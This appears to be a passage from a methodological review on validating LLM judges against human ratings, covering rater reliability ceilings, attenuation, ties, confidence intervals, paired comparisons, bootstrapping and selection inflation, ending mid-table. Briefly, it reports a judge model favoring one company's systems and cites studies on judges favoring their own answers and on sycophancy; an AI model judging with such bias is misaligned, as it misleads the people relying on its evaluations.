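Two other 2026 studies separate repeatability from correctness. In September, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* tested two small, locally run models. Each model scored the study's 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100.

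| Judge | Same score in all three runs | ρ with humans | Average difference from humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.26 | +23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.30 | +9.5 |

Both judges repeated their scores almost perfectly, but the scores were too high and ranked the essays poorly. Subtracting 23 points from every Llama score would correct the average but leave ρ at 0.26. This combination is worse than severity alone because the judges would also be unreliable for choosing the better response.

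The study doesn't report the judges' temperature, so it can't show whether a low setting produced the consistency. All the responses came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, and they could have been harder to rank if they were similar in quality. But the nine annotators' close agreement suggests that the differences were clear to people. The results may not apply to larger judges or better responses.

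The June study by Norman and colleagues tests much stronger models, all at temperature zero. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost identical repeatability, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.979 and 0.978 across runs. Gemini chose the correct answer 96% of the time and Qwen 65%, while guessing would give about 50%.

Repeatability and accuracy are somewhat related, however. Norman and colleagues report repeatability for 17 judges in their detailed results, though their text mentions only 16. Across the 17, repeatability on JudgeBench has a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with κ against the correct labels. With so few judges, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.1 to 0.7. Leaving out Qwen 3 8B raises the correlation to 0.62, so the overall figure depends heavily on one unusual model.

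We should expect some relationship between consistency and accuracy, because inconsistency limits accuracy. If a judge chooses between two verdicts and departs from its usual one 10% of the time on every item, it can be right at most 90% of the time on average.

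## A judge compared with the average of sixteen experts

Inconsistency among human raters limits how well any judge can appear to agree with them. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) compared a judge with 16 people who agreed with each other very little. The study examined how well language models advise managers on ambiguous business problems, such as whether to launch an AI companion that was making some test users emotionally dependent. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the advice, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored it from 1 to 5 on four dimensions.

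To validate the judge, the researchers had 16 practicing managers rate responses to ten scenarios on the same dimensions. That gave 40 observations, each with one judge score and 16 human scores. Spearman's ρ between the judge's scores and the managers' average scores was 0.715, while the average ρ across the 120 pairs of managers was 0.158. The researchers concluded that the judge matches the experts' consensus more consistently than any single expert matches another. That isn't quite true even on their own figures, because one pair of managers had a ρ of 0.88.

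| Dimension | ρ with managers' average | Judge's average | Managers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification quality | 0.915 | 3.30 | 4.45 |
| Constraint adherence | 0.898 | 3.20 | 4.66 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.700 | 3.50 | 4.59 |
| Actionability | 0.530 | 4.10 | 4.61 |
| All 40 observations | 0.715 | 3.53 | 4.58 |

Each dimension has only ten responses, and the result for actionability is not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute this result to scores near the top of the scale, which left few differences to rank. That may be true of the judge's scores, but the managers' averages were near the top on all four dimensions, and they were slightly higher for constraint adherence, where ρ was 0.898, than for actionability. With so few responses, chance could also explain much of the difference in correlation.

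The judge also scored about a point lower than the managers, a difference that ρ does not measure. The gap affects the study's largest finding, that the judge's average score for constraint adherence rose from 3.15 to 4.53 after people clarified the ambiguous tasks. The managers' average in the validation set was 4.66, so they might have seen a much smaller improvement.

### One manager against the other fifteen

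The correlations of 0.715 and 0.158 aren't comparable, because the first involves an average of 16 experts and the second involves individuals. Averaging cancels much of each person's idiosyncrasy, so almost anyone with some insight will correlate better with the average than with one colleague.

To see how much better, treat ρ as an ordinary correlation and suppose that each manager's score is a shared opinion plus independent personal noise. If two managers correlate at 0.158, the shared part makes up 15.8% of the variance in one manager's scores and the noise makes up 84.2%. Averaging 15 managers leaves the shared part alone and divides the noise by 15:

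variance of the average = 0.158 + 0.842 / 15 = 0.214

The remaining manager has only the shared part in common with that average, so the expected correlation is

0.158 / √(1 × 0.214) = 0.34

The judge's 0.715 is still about twice as high as this fairer baseline, but the gap shrinks from 0.56 to 0.37. The same reasoning gives an expected correlation of about 0.33 between the judge and one manager, which can be compared directly with the original 0.158. On these figures, the judge predicts a manager's scores better than another manager would.

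Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, compared a judge directly with individual people. Three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 209 recordings of customer-service calls. The researchers averaged the judge's correlations with each person and compared the result with the average correlation between pairs of people. The two averages differed by at most 0.07 on five of eight dimensions. The comparison is fair, but it provides weak support for the judge because the people hardly agreed with one another on those dimensions. For speech clarity, the judge's average was 0.08 and the human average was 0.01.

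Low human agreement can also hide a judge's mistakes. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which people label whether the second sentence follows from the first. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the human raters and 0.72 between the human majority and the judge's majority over repeated samples, which makes the judge look as good as a person. But on the 58% of items where all five people chose the same label, the judge's majority label was different 11% of the time. On the most disputed 16%, the judge scored well above the human baseline, with an alpha of 0.37 against 0.04. The researchers therefore recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement.

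### The ceiling set by the labels

Sunkavalli's dependability formula also works for human raters. It gives the average of all 16 managers a reliability, or share of variance that isn't noise, of 0.158 / (0.158 + 0.842 / 16) = 0.75. For an average of k ratings that each have reliability R, the same calculation is known as the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

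Noise in either set of scores pulls their correlation toward zero, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × judge reliability)

A judge that perfectly matched the managers' shared opinion would therefore have an expected correlation of √0.75 = 0.87 with their average. The judge's 0.715 is 83% of that ceiling. The ceiling is uncertain, since it would be 0.80 if the managers' true average correlation were 0.10, and 0.92 if it were 0.25.

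With fewer managers, the same judge would have looked much worse:

| Managers averaged | Ceiling for a perfect judge | Expected for this judge | Expected for another manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

A reported ρ is therefore hard to interpret without the number of raters and their agreement with each other. In the study of nine annotators who correlated at 0.967, one annotator would have been enough for a ceiling of 0.98. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, gives 3(1 − R) / R, rounded up, as the number of ratings per item needed for a reliability of at least 0.75, where R is the reliability of a single rating. In an existing collection of drawings with creativity ratings, R was 0.39, so five ratings would be enough. The same formula gives 16 for the managers,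 which is the number their study used.

Some ceilings are much lower. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges with workers' ratings, averaged by occupation. When the researchers split the workers into random halves, the two halves' averages correlated at only 0.049. This implies a reliability of 0.093 for the averages over all workers, which limits a judge's correlation with them to about 0.30. A judge with a correlation of 0.25 could therefore be close to the best possible result. The researchers treat this ceiling as approximate, and the interval they report for the 0.049 correlation implies a ceiling anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40.

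The upper bound for an ideal judge is the square root of the average rating's reliability, which is 0.87 for the managers. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the reliability itself as the bound, which would give 0.75 here. That is the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate panels of 16 managers, both of them noisy. An ideal judge has no noise, so it can correlate more strongly with a panel's average.

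### What averaging the judge's runs would add

The judge gave one score per observation, so its own noise may also have lowered the 0.715. The formulas above show how much averaging several runs would help for different levels of single-run reliability:

| Reliability of one judge run | 1 run | 5 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.715 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.715 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
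| 0.70 | 0.715 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

A judge that scores consistently gains little from averaging repeated runs. In Sunkavalli's audit, a single run had an average reliability of 0.88 on the Portuguese essays. At that level, averaging three runs would raise a correlation of 0.715 to about 0.75.

Averaging different judges could also cancel some of the consistent mistakes that remain after averaging repeated runs of one judge, but the Spearman–Brown formula may overstate the benefit. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) used the formula for a panel of five judges and treated the result as an upper bound, because consistent differences between companies' models don't average out like random noise.

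Researchers sometimes use the attenuation formula in reverse, estimating the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The result can exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation. If one judge run had a reliability of 0.60, the managerial study's estimated true correlation would be 0.715 / √(0.75 × 0.60) = 1.07. Either the judge is more reliable than 0.60 or one of the other estimates is wrong.

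*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) correlated two measures of how hard each training image was for an image-recognition model, separately for 100 classes of image. The corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1 in 70 classes, because some estimated reliabilities were near zero. The paper recommends correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and using the upper ends of their confidence intervals in the division to make the correction more cautious. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are independent. For judge validation, reporting the raw correlation alongside the ceiling is safer.

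### Ties

Ties lower ρ when one set of scores is finer than the other. The average of 16 managers can take many values, but a judge on a five-point scale can give only five, so at least eight of its 40 scores must have been the same.

Suppose people rank six responses from worst to best without ties, and a judge scores them 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. The judge never puts a worse response above a better one, but ρ is only 0.88. If it scores them 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, ρ falls to 0.65.

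The result also depends on how the software ranks ties. The standard method gives tied scores their average rank. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether judges favor their own answers, uses this method. Some ranking functions break ties by the order of the rows in the file. For the scores 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, this gives a ρ of 1 if the rows follow the human order, but 0.54 if that order is reversed within each group of ties. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the rows and calculating ρ again.

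### Narrow score ranges

A judge's ρ also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Suppose people score ten responses from 1 to 10, and the judge swaps each pair of neighbors, giving 2, 1, 4, 3 and so on up to 10, 9. Every score is off by one, but ρ is 0.94 across all ten responses, 0.60 among the best four, and −1 among the best two.

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) shows the effect in a task where judges assess whether two database entries describe the same thing. Three judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.92 overall, but at only 0.23 to 0.41 on the true matches, where human scores were all high. The authors consider whether the correct label in the prompt biased the judges, but acknowledge that the narrow range of human scores would lower the correlation anyway.

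Widening the range had the opposite effect in the voice-agent study. Its 209 recordings included 57 clips that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by adding noise. For audio clarity, the average correlation was 0.47 between two people and 0.25 between the judge and a person. On the 152 natural calls alone, these fell to 0.07 and 0.04. The higher figures mostly reflected the damaged clips, so they are weak evidence of how well either people or the judge can rank ordinary calls.

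When nearly every response is good, raw agreement can be high while ρ is near zero. On the handling of accents, where the average human score was 4.88 out of 5, the judge came within one point of the human average on 92% of recordings, yet its average ρ with individual people was 0.04. A program that always answered 5 would probably also have come within a point on most recordings. If a judge gives every item the same score, ρ is undefined because the formula requires dividing by zero. This happened in *Building from Scratch* (2025), a study of legal translation, when DeepSeek-V3 scored nine models on how much of the required terminology they covered and gave all nine an 85.

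Reliability depends on the items in the same way. A judge whose scores have a noise variance of 0.25 has a reliability of 0.80 if the responses' quality has a variance of 1, but 0.50 if the responses are more similar and their quality has a variance of 0.25. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore criticizes an earlier study for treating low reliability as proof that a model lacks the ability to judge.

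### Single items and whole systems

A judge can be poor at scoring individual responses but good at ranking the systems that wrote them. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for two ways to calculate the correlation. The sample-level version correlates the systems' scores on each question and averages the results. The system-level version averages each system's scores over all questions, then calculates one correlation.

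In this example, people and a judge score three systems on three questions:

| | Human scores for A, B, C | Judge scores for A, B, C | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.5 |
| Question 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 |
| Question 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | −0.5 |
| Average score | 2.67, 2, 1.33 | 2.67, 2, 1.33 | 1 |

The sample-level correlation is the average of the first three figures, 0.17. The system-level correlation is 1, because the judge's mistakes cancel out.

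*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured both levels on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The comparisons covered nine systems, which form 36 pairs in a ranking.

| Judge | κ with individual votes | ρ with human ranking | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.97 | 2 of 36 |
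| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.22 | 15 of 36 |

Haiku's κ is low partly because only one user voted on each comparison. Han and Kim also excluded human ties but allowed the judges to declare ties, so each of Haiku's ties, 17.5% of its verdicts, counted as a disagreement. Random disagreements like these mostly cancel over thousands of comparisons, so Haiku's ranking can be nearly perfect even though its κ is 0.27.

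A judge's consistent preferences don't cancel out across verdicts. GPT-6 Luna favored Anthropic's systems much more than Arena's voters did, and its ranking was little better than chance. Han and Kim had predicted that the judges' rankings would hold up despite low agreement on individual verdicts, but the typical judge missed the threshold they had set in advance. Haiku's better ranking doesn't mean it is more accurate than Opus, since its preferences may just be closer to those of the voters.

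Agreement with human labels should be measured at the level where the judge will be used. A system-level ρ supports using a judge for a leaderboard, but not for filtering individual responses. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reporting agreement on individual labels even when the aim is to rank systems, because a good overall ranking can hide errors that may matter for future systems.

### Kendall's tau, Pearson's r and weighted kappa

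Kendall's tau is based on the number of pairs in the right and wrong order, as described earlier, and Pearson's r uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's κ that gives partial credit for near misses. It has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and a common choice is to measure disagreement by the squared distance between the scores. The four measures can give quite different results for the same judge:

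| Human scores | Judge scores | ρ | Tau | r | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Neighbors swapped | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

Tau is often lower than ρ on the same data, so a tau of 0.61 in one study may be no worse than a ρ of 0.72 in another. The managerial study got both figures from the same scores, and its r was 0.73. Only weighted κ falls in the last row, where the judge is always one point too low. Ordinary κ would be −0.23 there, because it penalizes a one-point miss as heavily as a four-point one.

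The choice of agreement measure can decide which judges pass. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, and 36 reached an r of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of them also passed a test that compared their κ with the agreement among people. Correlation itself can be computed in many ways. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compares 12, combining Pearson, Spearman and Kendall with four ways of grouping the scores.

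### How often researchers validate their judges

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of 3,334 papers on text generation, 679 used an LLM judge, and 254 of those (37%) compared the judge with human ratings. The paper's headline figure of under 8% is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which had no judge to validate.

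The rate was similar in 2025, when 46% of the papers used a judge and 16% validated one, about a third of those that used a judge. Some of the others may have relied on earlier validation of the same judge, though that is weak support if the task or responses differed. Many could have compared the judge with human raters with little extra work. Of 179 papers that used both but reported no comparison, 76% had both assess at least one of the same qualities.

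Yang and colleagues also found that judges' median correlations with people were around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, and concluded that judges struggle with these specific qualities. But correlations would also be low if the human ratings were noisy, or if nearly all the texts were fluent and their ratings varied little. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges correlated better with people on qualities where people agreed more with each other. Without knowing the highest correlation achievable for each quality, it is hard to tell how much the judges are responsible for the low correlations.

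*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared the correlations from 13 of them, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. The managerial study's 0.715 would fall near the middle, but that is little evidence of its quality because the 13 studies differed in both measure and task. Ten used Pearson's r and three used Spearman's ρ, and their tasks ranged from counseling to clinical summaries.

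Even within one study, the choice of human reference can change the result substantially. One judge in the healthcare review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Some gap is inevitable. For example, a judge with an independent 60% chance of agreeing with each of three experts on a yes-or-no question will agree with at least one of them 94% of the time and with the majority 65% of the time.

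## What 432 human-rated samples can show

Researchers estimate ρ from a limited sample of items, whichever human reference they choose. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) reports a ρ of 0.86 between its LLM judge and human raters on 432 samples.

The study tested ways of steering a language model's output toward a chosen trait, either through the prompt or by changing the model's internal activations. GPT-4.1-mini scored how well each output expressed the trait, from 0 to 4, and people scored 432 of the outputs. The traits were defined at three levels of detail. In one example, level 1 is autonomy, level 2 is autonomy expressed through self-directed choices, and level 3 requires the word "self-authored". The rank correlation (ρ) between the judge's scores and the human scores was 0.81 at level 1, 0.83 at level 2 and 0.96 at level 3.

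### What the samples contain

The paper gives the total number of samples but not the number at each level. The benchmark's three main domains are personality, sentiment and language features, and each has eight concepts per level, or 72 in all. The researchers compared six conditions: no steering, two kinds of prompt and three activation methods. One output per concept and condition would give 72 × 6 = 432, so each level probably has 144 samples and each concept six. (A fourth domain, on reasoning, would bring the number of concepts to 96 and the samples per concept to 4.5, so the validation probably left it out.)

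People checked only the concept score. The judge also scored how well each output followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The paper's main comparison of methods uses the harmonic mean of all three scores, so the 0.86 supports only one of its three components.

Severity doesn't seem to be a problem for that ingredient, since the weighted κ across all samples was 0.87, the same as the Pearson correlation.

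### An interval for ρ

Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, give a standard error for Spearman's ρ. It applies after a transformation:

z = artanh(ρ) = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

standard error of z = √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3))

The transformation is useful because ρ can't exceed 1. The true value can be further below an estimate of 0.86 than above it, so a symmetric interval around the estimate would be slightly wrong. The z scale has no upper limit, and errors on it are roughly symmetric.

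For ρ = 0.86 and n = 432, z is 1.293 and its standard error is √(1.370 / 429) = 0.0565. Going 1.96 standard errors to each side of z gives limits of 1.183 and 1.404, which tanh converts to correlations of 0.83 and 0.89.

The same steps give an interval for each level, assuming 144 samples in each:

| Level | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.97 |
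| All | 0.86 | 0.83 to 0.89 |

The data can't distinguish levels 1 and 2. Their z values differ by 0.061, with a standard error of 0.138. A difference this small would be significant only with about 2,750 samples per level. Level 3 does differ from the other two, since its z value is more than five standard errors above level 2's.

Bonett and Wright tested their formula on simulated data, with 20,000 samples for each condition. For true correlations up to 0.9, their 95% intervals contained the true value between 95.0% and 95.8% of the time, even with 20 items. Intervals from an older formula contained it only about 92% of the time at a correlation of 0.9. Bonett and Wright recommend their formula for correlations below 0.95, so the interval for level 3 is slightly outside the formula's intended range. Their simulated data also had no ties, while a scale from 0 to 4 produces many, so all four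 intervals are approximate.

This table gives the intervals for other validation sets:

| Items | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 to 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0.73 to 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.33 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.40 to 0.58 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.66 to 0.73 | 0.83 to 0.87 |

With 50 items, a mediocre judge and a good one can easily produce the same result. Weaker correlations take more items to measure equally precisely. According to Bonett and Wright, a confidence interval with a total width of 0.1 requires 269 items if ρ is about 0.8, 503 if it is 0.7 and 975 if it is 0.5. Researchers who don't know which correlation to expect should plan for the lower one.

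These intervals account only for random variation in which items were sampled. They don't correct for noise in the human labels, which can keep ρ low however large the sample is.

### Pooling different groups

The overall 0.86 combines three levels, and combining groups can change ρ a great deal. In both of these examples, people and a judge score two groups of three responses:

| | Group A: human, judge | Group B: human, judge | ρ within each group | ρ for all six |
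|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling raises ρ | 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 | 4, 5, 6 and 5, 6, 4 | −0.5 | 0.66 |
| Pooling lowers ρ | 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 3 | 1 | −0.54 |

In the top row, the judge ranks responses poorly within a group but correctly rates group B as better. In the bottom row, it ranks the responses within each group perfectly but scores group B far too low.

Pooling made little difference in the steering study, where the correlations at the three levels average 0.87. But the same effect may explain much of the 0.96 at level 3. Xu and colleagues attribute that result to clearer concepts, which is reasonable because checking whether a word appears is easy. The scores at that level are also unusually spread out. With no steering and with two of the activation methods, the average concept score at level 3 was at most 0.41 for every model and domain, while the two kinds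 of prompt averaged between 1.89 and 3.32.

Suppose half of the level 3 samples get a 0 from both the judge and people, and the other half have no ties. Even if the judge ranked the other half at random, its expected ρ across all level 3 samples would be 0.86. To reach 0.96, it would need a correlation of only about 0.7 on that half, which is lower than its results at levels 1 and 2. The high ρ is good evidence that the judge can tell whether an output contains the required feature, but weaker evidence that it can rank the outputs that do.

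This matters most when a judge has to choose among several answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that a pooled correlation reflects both this ability and the ability to tell which prompts tend to get good answers. If some prompts are much easier than others, a judge can have a decent pooled correlation and still be bad at picking the best answer. The sample-level correlation avoids this problem.

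Agreement can also depend on which model wrote the answers. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's scores with those of experts on seven models' answers to prompts in Russian. The correlation was 0.62 for T-pro's answers and 0.77 for those of OpenAI's o1. Validating the judge on o1's answers alone would have overstated its agreement with experts on most of the other models.

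### Comparing two judges

Researchers often want to know which of two judges, prompts or temperatures gives better agreement with human ratings. The usual mistake is to calculate an interval for each and check whether the two overlap.

Suppose two judges score the same 300 items, and their scores correlate with human ratings at 0.50 and 0.57. The separate confidence intervals, 0.40 to 0.58 and 0.48 to 0.65, overlap considerably. But if the two judges' scores correlate at 0.8 with each other, the difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02). A set of items that happens to raise one judge's correlation with human ratings usually raises the other's too, and this shared error cancels out when one correlation is subtracted from the other.

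A formula by the psychologist James Steiger takes the shared luck into account. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

standard error of z₁ − z₂ = √((2 − 2c) / (n − 3))

c = [r(1 − 2m²) − ½m²(1 − 2m² − r²)] / (1 − m²)²

Here m is the average of the two judges' correlations with people, r is the correlation between the judges, and c measures how closely the two estimates move together from sample to sample.

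With m = 0.5 and r = 0.8, c is 0.74. For 300 items, the standard error is √(0.516 / 297) = 0.042, so the z values must differ by at least 1.96 × 0.042 = 0.082 for the difference to be significant. Near ρ = 0.5, a small change in ρ is about 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 times the change in z, so the judges' correlations must differ by at least about 0.06.

A study designed around that threshold would be too small, because if the true gap were 0.06, the observed gap would fall short of the threshold about half the time. Power is the chance that a study gets a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or about 0.09 here.

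The correlation between the judges makes a large difference. All of these figures assume that each judge's correlation with people is near 0.5:

| Correlation between judges | Gap needed for significance, 300 items | Gap detected with 80% power, 300 items | Items for 80% power if the gap is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 240 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 2,200 |
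| Separate items for each judge | 0.12 | 0.17 | 3,500 per judge |

Scores from two similar prompts for one model may well correlate at 0.95, so testing both prompts on the same few hundred items can reveal a fairly small difference between them. Detecting a gap of 0.05 would take 7,000 human-labelled items if each prompt were tested on separate items, instead of 900 if both were tested on the same ones.

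Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) use fictional data to demonstrate *cocor*, a free program for comparing correlations. The correlation was 0.32 in a group of 291 people and 0.20 in a separate group of 334. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.03 to 0.26, so even a gap of 0.12 between separate samples of this size wasn't significant.

Steiger's formula is for Pearson correlations. A rough adjustment for Spearman's ρ is to multiply the variance by Bonett and Wright's factor of 1 + ρ²/2, which would raise the 900 items to about 1,030. Unusual score distributions can cause larger errors. García‐Pérez simulated ten tests for comparing two correlations that share a variable, including Steiger's, and none was accurate for every kind of non-normal data.

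### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap avoids most of these assumptions by using the data to imitate drawing new samples. With 300 items, the software picks 300 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates both judges' correlations on these items and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

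The bootstrap is paired because each resample uses the same items for both judges. *Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* (2026) uses this method for image models, with 2,000 resamples. It warns that separate intervals can't show whether a difference is reliable, because they ignore the correlation between scores on the same images.

Sayyad and colleagues bootstrapped their correlations but compared the intervals separately. On seven of eight dimensions, the interval for agreement between people overlapped with the interval for agreement between the judge and people. They treated this as evidence that the judge was comparable to a human rater. For the handling of accents, the human interval ran from −0.01 to 0.29 and the judge's from −0.12 to 0.17. These results are compatible with no gap or with agreement between people being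 0.2 higher. Bootstrapping the difference would have shown how large a gap the data could rule out.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated small AI evaluations and warns against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. A sample of 30 may contain none of the rare items that cause large disagreements, and resampling can't add them.

Researchers also have to decide what to resample. For their conclusion to hold for new systems as well as new prompts, they have to resample both, and *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) develops methods for doing so. Xu and colleagues' samples come from three models and six conditions, so resampling only the outputs would give little evidence of how well the judge would score a new steering method.

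### Items that share a concept

The formulas above assume that items are independent, but the steering study probably has six samples for each concept. If the judge misunderstands a concept, it may misjudge all six. A standard correction estimates how many independent items would carry the same information:

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)w)

Here k is the number of samples per concept and w measures how similar their errors are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The paper doesn't report w, but we can try several values:

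| w | Effective n | 95% interval for ρ = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 432 | 0.83 to 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 288 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 173 | 0.81 to 0.90 |
| 1 | 72 | 0.77 to 0.92 |

Even in the worst case, the judge's correlation is still high. Clustering could be somewhat worse, because the concepts also seem to fall into related groups. The examples for autonomy, self-directed choice and "self-authored" are versions of one idea, so a misunderstanding could affect all three levels.

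Clustering is a bigger concern when a study starts with fewer items. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) had 15 people rate the quality of analogies in 90 texts, three versions for each of 30 concepts. The researchers averaged the ratings for each text and treated the 90 averages as independent observations. Averaging avoids counting 15 ratings of one text as 15 items, but the three texts on the same concept may still share errors.

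The study reports a ρ of 0.66 between the judge and human raters, with a bootstrap interval of 0.53 to 0.76. If each concept's three texts carried only as much information as one, the interval would be about 0.36 to 0.84. The correct width is probably between these two. Resampling whole concepts, with each concept's three texts kept together, would give an estimate of it.

The study also reports ρ separately for three models, based on 30 items each. It was 0.81 for Qwen (confidence interval 0.59 to 0.91) and 0.50 for Llama (0.15 to 0.74). The paper attributes Llama's lower figure to the weaker effect of steering on that model. This may be right, but chance is also a reasonable explanation, because the difference has a p-value of about 0.06 even before any correction for clustering.

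### Choosing the best prompt on the validation set

Researchers often try many prompts or settings, keep the one that agrees best with the human labels, and report its ρ on the same labels. This makes the judge look better than it is, because the chosen prompt or setting scored highest partly by happening to suit those items.

Suppose that 20 prompts are equally good, with a true ρ of 0.5, and that the scores from any two of them have a correlation of 0.8. On 300 items, each prompt's measured ρ has a standard error of about 0.044. Half of that is chance error shared by all the prompts, and the remaining 0.022 varies between them. The best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winning prompt's measured ρ would be 0.54 on average.

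If the prompts were equally good, the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones would still be about 0.08. That exceeds the 0.06 needed for significance when two prompts are chosen in advance, so a researcher who tested only those two would usually find a "significant" difference.

Picking the best of six temperatures for one judge inflates the result less if the judge's scores barely change between temperatures. With a correlation of 0.95 between any two temperatures, the expected inflation is about 0.01.

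*DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models support people in crisis, measured the inflation directly. It compared 455 panels of judges on 75 tasks and kept the one that agreed best with clinicians, with a κ of 0.732. It then repeated the selection with some tasks held out and measured agreement only on those tasks. The κ was 0.726 with one task held out at a time and 0.721 with a fifth of the tasks held out.

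An inflation of about 0.01 is surprisingly small for a choice among 455 options, probably because the panels were so similar. There are 455 ways to choose three judges out of 15, and if that is how the researchers formed the panels, many would have shared two members. With a fifth of the tasks held out, the procedure chose the original panel only about half the time, but the alternatives did nearly as well.

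The same problem arises when researchers choose a cutoff, such as the score at which an answer passes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that choosing the best cutoff and reporting its performance on the same small set gives optimistic estimates. Arawjo notes that systems for building LLM judges rarely separate the data used to adjust a judge from the data used to validate it.

Using separate items to choose the prompt and to report ρ need not reduce precision much. With 300 labelled items, a researcher could choose the prompt on 100 and report ρ on the other 200. At ρ = 0.5, this would widen the interval only from 0.40–0.58 to 0.38–0.60. But 100 items are too few to choose reliably among similar prompts. Repeating the selection with different items held out, as in *DistressBench*, makes better use of scarce labels.

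Xu and colleagues took this precaution with their steering methods, choosing the strength of each activation method on separate validation questions before measuring its performance on the test questions. A judge's prompt likewise needs to be chosen on different samples from those used to measure its agreement with human ratings.

### Thirty items at three temperatures

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, ρ between the judge's average scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed near 0.88 at three temperatures, but the test used only 30 responses:

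| Temperature | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.884 | 0.74 to 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.893 | 0.76 to 0.95 |
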